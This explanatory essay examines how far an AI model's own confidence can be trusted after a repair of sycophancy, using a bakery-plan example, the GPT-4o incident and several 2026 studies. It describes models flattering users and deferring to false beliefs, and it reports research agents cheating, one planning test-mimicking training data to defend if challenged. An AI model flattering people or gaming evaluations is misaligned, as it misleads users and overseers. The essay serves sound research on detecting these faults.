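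The assistant may also find the company's assurance convincing, but this is hardly evidence that the repair worked, because an assistant that was still agreeable would probably accept the assurance too. If the repair worked, the assistant may believe so because the page gives some reason to, but if it failed, the assistant may believe the same thing because the owner hopes it is true, since she would like to keep the yes it gave her.

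The page announcing the correction is still evidence. To judge how strong it is, the assistant should consider what a reader who had never gone through approval training, such as the owner's accountant, would conclude from it. With the numbers above, the accountant would put the chance of a successful repair at 70%. If the assistant started from this figure and then added a few points because the page seemed persuasive, it would be counting the announcement twice.

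The assistant may understand the page perfectly and still be too easily persuaded by it, which is a slightly different worry from the one about local damage. It can correct for this by basing its estimate on how often such announcements are true and giving no extra weight to its own impression of the company's sincerity.

### From 63% to 74%

In the earlier example, half of all plans are sound and the assistant's own judgement is right 80% of the time. It should be 63% confident in a yes if it still echoes the owner in 40% of cases, and 80% confident if it never does.

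Now give the repair a 70% chance of having removed all the echoing and a 30% chance of having changed nothing. Out of 1,000 plans, we would expect the following:

| State of the assistant | Plans | Times it says yes | Times the yes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair worked | 700 | 350 | 280 |
| The repair failed | 300 | 210 | 132 |
| Total | 1,000 | 560 | 412 |

The assistant should therefore be 412/560, or about 74%, confident in a yes. The earlier formula gives the same result if we use the average echo rate, which is now 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12:

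$$\frac{0.12 + 0.88 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.12} = \frac{0.824}{1.12} \approx 0.74$$

A yes is some evidence that the repair failed, because the faulty assistant says yes to 70% of plans and the repaired one to only 50%. Taking 70% of 80 and 30% of 63 ignores this evidence, so the result, 75%, is slightly too high. After a single yes, the chance that the repair worked falls from 70% to 350/560, or about 63%. After yeses to five different owners, it falls to about 30%. The company can see all five conversations, but the assistant can see only the one it is in.

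The agent should still be 80% confident in a "no" answer, whether or not the repair worked. That answer also raises the probability of a successful repair from 70% to about 80%.

The news of the correction has therefore removed a good part of the doubt, but not all of it. For the owner, the chance that a plan the assistant has approved is unsound falls from 37% to 26%, compared with 20% for an assistant that certainly doesn't echo. Confidence in a yes depends on the chance of a successful repair as follows:

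| Chance that the repair removed all echoing | Confidence in a yes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 74% |
| 90% | 78% |
| 99% | 80% |

A partial repair can have the same effect. If the assistant knew that later training had cut its echo rate from 40% to 12%, it should again be 74% confident in a yes. The calculation also assumes that the repair left the assistant's own judgement as good as before. If the extra training removed all the echoing but lowered the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 75%, the assistant should be only 75% confident in a yes, even if everyone knew that the echoing had gone.

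### What would close the gap?

More assurances from the company would help little, since a company that had missed the fault in its tests would give the same assurances in good faith. The assistant needs evidence that would probably look different if the repair had failed.

A tester could reuse the earlier comparison, in which a hopeful owner and a hostile rival submit the same plan to fresh copies of the model. If the repair worked completely, the answer should never change with the user. An unrepaired model would change its answer on 40% of plans, so it would pass the test on five plans in a row with a probability of only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the model passes all five, the chance that the repair worked rises from 70% to

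$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.078} \approx 0.97$$

and the assistant should be about 79% confident in a yes. Five plans are enough here only because the example allows for complete success or complete failure. A model that still echoed in 5% of cases would pass the same test about three times in four, so a tester who wanted to rule that out would need many more plans.

The tester should ideally have no stake in the result, and should test the version of the model the owner uses, on plans like hers. An average over all kinds of questions could hide the fault, because a model can stop agreeing with false statements about exercise and still flatter people about their businesses.

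The assistant can't do any of this within its conversation with the owner, but it can suggest that she open a new conversation and present the plan as a competitor's. A second yes would remove her doubt, even if she knows nothing about the repair. If the new copy says no, the copies are giving her the answer she seems to want, and she learns nothing about the bakery from either answer.

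## How can anyone tell whether a correction worked?

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it, and the results mostly looked good, but the updated model still flattered people. Checking whether a later repair has worked will also require tests, so it matters why these tests missed the fault.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI tested the new model on prepared questions about mathematics, coding and general chat. Experienced staff also talked with it at length, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares people using the new version with people using the old one. The model did well on the prepared questions, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the staff felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody was specifically measuring sycophancy, and OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the staff's vague unease.

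The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. Users will give good ratings to a model that has learned to please them at the expense of the truth.

OpenAI also suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to cause the fault. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. So a developer can test every change separately and still miss a fault in the finished model.

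OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

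OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users like the model. It also planned to let some volunteers try updates early. These promises make it more likely that OpenAI will catch the next fault, but they aren't evidence of how sycophantic a later model is. A restored old version is easier to trust than a retrained faulty one, because people have already used the old version for some time. But OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test when it launched the old version either.

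### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues, who explained how training on ratings can amplify agreement, also propose a remedy. During training, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where β is again the strength of the optimisation, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting answers. In the earlier example, agreement scored 1 and correction scored 0, and training raised agreement from 30% to 54%. The formula gives a penalty of 1, which makes the scores equal, so agreement stays at 30%. If training would have reduced agreement anyway, the penalty is zero.

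Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that meet this condition, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The developer therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the ratings. But a model that started out endorsing 30% of false beliefs may still endorse 30% of them.

The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so somebody has to know whether it is. It is easy to check the belief that muscle turns into fat, but nobody knows in advance whether a bakery will last five years. If the developer penalised all agreement instead, the model would learn to contradict owners whose plans are sound.

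The developer also needs software that reliably detects agreement. Faint praise is hard to tell from neutrality, and training tends to find answers that the detector misjudges. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty for an idealised form of training and haven't measured its effect, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a similar agreement signal when choosing among candidate answers reduced sycophancy.

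### Training on better examples

An older remedy changes a model's training examples. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues trained models on simple artificial prompts in which the user's stated opinion was unrelated to whether a claim was true. A model can do well on these only by ignoring the opinion.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten faults in small models. Sycophancy was one of the ten, and 98% of the methods that the agents proposed for it built on Wei's idea by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. (Zhang, Sleight and Benton report in *A3* (2026) that another automated system also reduced sycophancy.)

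Chen and colleagues measured a method's success by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, reports results between 26% and 96% across the ten faults. On sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons, each based on single runs. This suggests sycophancy was among the harder faults to fix. If a model starts at 50% on a test, closing 29% of the gap raises its score to only about 65%.

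For every fault, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. But the models became somewhat worse at following instructions in all ten cases, and the check for lost abilities could miss a drop of about ten points.

Relying on a single test is risky. In some of the study's extra runs, the agents had to propose more novel methods. The winning method for sycophancy did at least as well as the usual ones on the tests it was tuned for, but worse in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor. A developer who looked only at the first set of scores would have had no reason to prefer the usual methods.

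The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The monitor caught these attempts, and none became a reported method. In one, an agent planned to use training data that copied the form of a sycophancy test, and to defend this as a generic pattern if challenged. A model trained on such data could learn to recognise the test and still flatter people everywhere else.

### Opposite hints

Suppose the bakery owner mentions that a college with 3,000 students is about to open across the road. The assistant should now rate her plan more highly. If researchers counted every shift towards the user's view as sycophancy, they would mark this as a fault, so they need to distinguish deference from a response to new evidence.

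Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, do this by asking the same question with opposite hints. In one version the user adds "It is certainly the case", and in the other "It is certainly not the case". Neither hint contains any evidence. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{hint towards yes})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{hint towards no})}$$

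A score of 0 means the hints made no difference, and a score of 1 means a yes was ten times as likely when the user hinted at it. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, so Bhalla and Gligorić could use debate questions and moral disputes from Reddit. They found mostly positive scores in six models. On the moral disputes, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13. A score of 0.52 means the hint made the matching verdict roughly three times as likely.

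The largest scores are less informative. When Mistral had to choose the better of two written answers, one kind of hint gave a score of 5.97. With 500 questions, a score above about 2.7 is possible only if the model never chose the answer that the user hinted against, and the exact score then depends mostly on the tiny constant in the formula.

Bhalla and Gligorić also tried telling the models not to be sycophantic. This helped some models but made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more. They got better results by showing the model ten worked examples in which it considered what it would say if the user had hinted the opposite. With these examples, Claude Opus 4.6's score on strongly worded debate hints fell from 1.40 to 0.02. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet still responded to real evidence when it used this method.

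### How far the answer moves with the user

A model can defer to a user without reversing its answer. An assistant with serious doubts about the bakery might tell the owner that it "could be challenging but has real promise". Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measure such partial deference in *Pander Score*. For each of 349 factual claims, they wrote about 32 prompts, in which the user's tone ranged from sceptical to convinced. Other language models then estimated how confident each prompt and each reply sounded.

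The Pander Score is 100 times the slope of the reply's confidence against the user's, with both measured in log-odds. Suppose a model sounds 50% sure of a claim when the user sounds undecided. When the user sounds 90% sure, the model will sound about 61% sure if its score is 20 and about 82% sure if its score is 70.

Botas and colleagues tested 18 models from eight developers. These are the scores for some of the flagship models of August 2026:

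| Model | Developer | When the user asks a question | When the user assigns a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models deferred more to a claim when the user assigned a task that relied on it than when the user asked about it. For example, an assistant might question a forecast of 200 customers a day if the owner asks about it, but copy the number into a loan application without comment. The researchers counted only tasks where the truth of the claim clearly mattered to the user or someone else. A test of only questions could therefore make a correction look much more complete than it is.

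The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. Two language models wrote the prompts, and every model's score on questions was 8 to 22 points higher with one writer's prompts than with the other's. So Claude Fable 5's score of 1 may combine slight deference on one set with a slight tendency to contradict users on the other.

Botas and colleagues chose claims on which a user was unlikely to have information the model lacked, and removed prompts that contained new evidence, so the right score is close to zero. It would be higher if the user were a bakery owner who had worked on the street for years, because her confidence would be some evidence about the customers. A score of zero can also come from a model that never changes its answers.

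### Resisting users and resisting evidence

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad investigate that last possibility. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a statement supporting one answer, and varied the statement's source. Models followed a user's mistaken belief, but they followed the same mistake far more often when it seemed to come from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. They also followed a source more often when the prompt claimed it was more accurate.

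The researchers also told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how far a user's mistake moved the answer. The deference is therefore probably more than politeness towards a reader, which makes it more likely that an owner's hopes affect the assistant's actual estimate. But approval training could still have caused the deference, since a habit learned by pleasing people may persist even when the user won't see the answer.

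The researchers then compared how often models adopted an answer from a user and from a source described as reliable. On half the questions, the model had been wrong and the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Sonnet is too easily led. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it barely distinguishes a reliable source from a user.

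Instructions and other simple remedies for sycophancy had a similar side effect. The more a remedy reduced a model's deference to users, the less willing the model usually became to accept corrections from reliable sources.

The researchers found a possible reason in two small open models. They set 1,000 of the models' billions of weights to zero, chosen because they supported deference to users. Sycophancy fell and general abilities hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When they searched separately for weights that support learning from such sources, they found about a third of the same 1,000.

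### When a repair goes too far

Suppose a developer trains the bakery assistant to stop flattering owners and overdoes it. In 40% of cases it used to say yes whatever the figures showed, and now it says no in those cases instead. In the other 60%, it still judges for itself and is right 80% of the time. A test that contains only unsound plans would rate it the best of the three versions here:

| Version of the assistant | Unsound plans approved | Sound plans rejected |
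|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 52% | 12% |
| After a perfect repair | 20% | 20% |
| After an excessive repair | 12% | 52% |

The excessive repair has reversed the bias. When this assistant says yes, it is right 80% of the time, but when it says no, it is right only 63% of the time. If it knew only that it had done very well on a test of unsound plans, it might put too much trust in its "no" verdicts, which are the less reliable ones. The developer needs to test the assistant on sound plans too.

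Something like this can happen to real models. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict users' hints on Bhalla and Gligorić's debate questions, and their worked examples made it do so more. Its average score on strongly worded hints fell to −0.37, so it was less than half as likely to say yes when the user hinted at yes as when they hinted at no. A user could still influence its answers by hinting at the opposite of what they wanted to hear.

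*Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) explains how common training methods can produce this trade-off. These methods reward a model for holding firm when a user merely pushes back and for changing its answer when a source offers testimony, whether or not the source is reliable. Yang and Yeung trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way and varied the weight given to changing its answer. At one extreme, the model rejected 85% of worthless testimony but never accepted reliable testimony. At the other, it accepted 97% of reliable testimony but rejected none of the worthless kind. Before training, it had accepted 67% of reliable testimony and rejected 52% of worthless testimony, so training had weakened its ability to tell them apart.

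Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples in which a source contradicted it and stated the source's own accuracy. The model should switch to the source's answer only when that accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer, as with the accountant who disagreed about the bakery plan.

After training on such examples, the model made the right choice in 84% of cases, up from 64%. In a simpler test, it also accepted reliable testimony and rejected worthless testimony in every case, although it still gave in to pressure alone about a quarter of the time. Teaching it to imitate good answers, without comparing them with bad ones, didn't work.

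This is encouraging because it shows that a model can become less gullible without becoming stubborn. But the model relied on a source's claimed accuracy even when a separate audit contradicted it. A bakery owner could exploit this by saying that 95% of her forecasts come true. And the researchers have tried the method only on small models and artificial problems where the right response follows from the numbers.

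### Questions that nobody can check

Most tests of sycophancy use questions with known answers, so that researchers know when a model should disagree. The bakery assistant needs to know whether good results on those questions are any evidence that its verdicts on business plans are reliable.

Tests of whether an agent defers to users' false beliefs may provide little evidence about whether it would overpraise the bakery owner's work when she asks for its opinion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that the two behaviours share a mechanism.

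Training may also push errors towards questions that are hard to check. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues make a related argument about AI systems that do safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Optimisation removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so those that remain are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. If raters corrected a model's flattery whenever they noticed it, the flattery that survived would be the kind they didn't notice.

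Tests with opposite hints, like the earlier comparison between a hopeful owner and a rival, don't need a right answer, so researchers can run them on business plans as easily as on trivia. But they can't detect optimism that doesn't depend on who is asking.

A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. Nobody can know today whether the bakery will survive five years, but a tester can give the assistant the plans of bakeries that opened in 2019 and compare its verdicts with the outcomes, provided that its training text didn't cover those bakeries. Disputed moral questions have no similar record of outcomes to check its opinions against.

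### What outsiders add

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else, but it also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Suppose a failed repair has a 30% chance of passing any one test. If the developer runs five independent tests and announces only the passes, it has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass to announce. If an outsider commits in advance to a single test and publishes the result either way, the chance of a misleading pass is 30%. The developer could make the same commitment, but readers would have to trust it to publish a failure.

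Outsiders may also look for faults that the developer overlooked. Within two days of the GPT-4o release, ordinary use exposed a fault that OpenAI's own checks had missed. Researchers can measure a model's Pander Score without access to its internal workings, so they don't need the developer to agree to the test or approve the questions. The results also let readers compare models from different companies on the same scale.

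A developer's overall figure can be much less helpful. Anthropic's own researchers took part in the study by Chen and colleagues, in which the released Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72% on an automated audit of all ten faults together. That score doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is sycophancy.

Outside tests can share the weaknesses of the models they measure. Botas and colleagues used language models to judge how confident the replies sounded, and those judges have probably had approval training too. The judges' ratings matched those of human readers fairly well (a correlation of 0.77), and using a judge from a third company did not reverse any clear difference between two models. Bhalla and Gligorić also point out that once a test is published, developers can train models to do well on it without making them less sycophantic in general.

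Any result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and OpenAI's experience suggests that a few apparently harmless changes can disrupt a model's behaviour. If a company updates its assistant after the outsiders have tested it, somebody needs to repeat the test.

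### A record the assistant can read

Suppose an independent tester gives the assistant 200 old business plans, each presented by a hopeful owner, and then looks up what happened to the businesses. The assistant approves 100 of the plans, and 78 of those businesses survived. If the bakery owner pastes in this result, the assistant has a figure for its own reliability under almost exactly its current conditions. If it approves the bakery plan, it should be about 78% confident that the bakery will survive, although with only 100 approvals the true rate could easily be anywhere from 69% to 85%.

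The assistant can use this record without knowing how often it echoes owners, how the company tried to repair it or whether the repair was complete. All of these affect how many of the approved businesses survived, so the record already reflects them. The record would be equally useful if the assistant had never had a fault. It also avoids the problem with Roxanne's petrol gauge, because the tester found out independently which businesses had stayed open.

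The record is less reliable the more the new plan differs from the old ones. If the tester used plans for restaurants in large cities and the owner wants to open a bakery in a village, the assistant should treat 78% as a rough guide. It should also check that the tester chose the plans, not the owner or the company.
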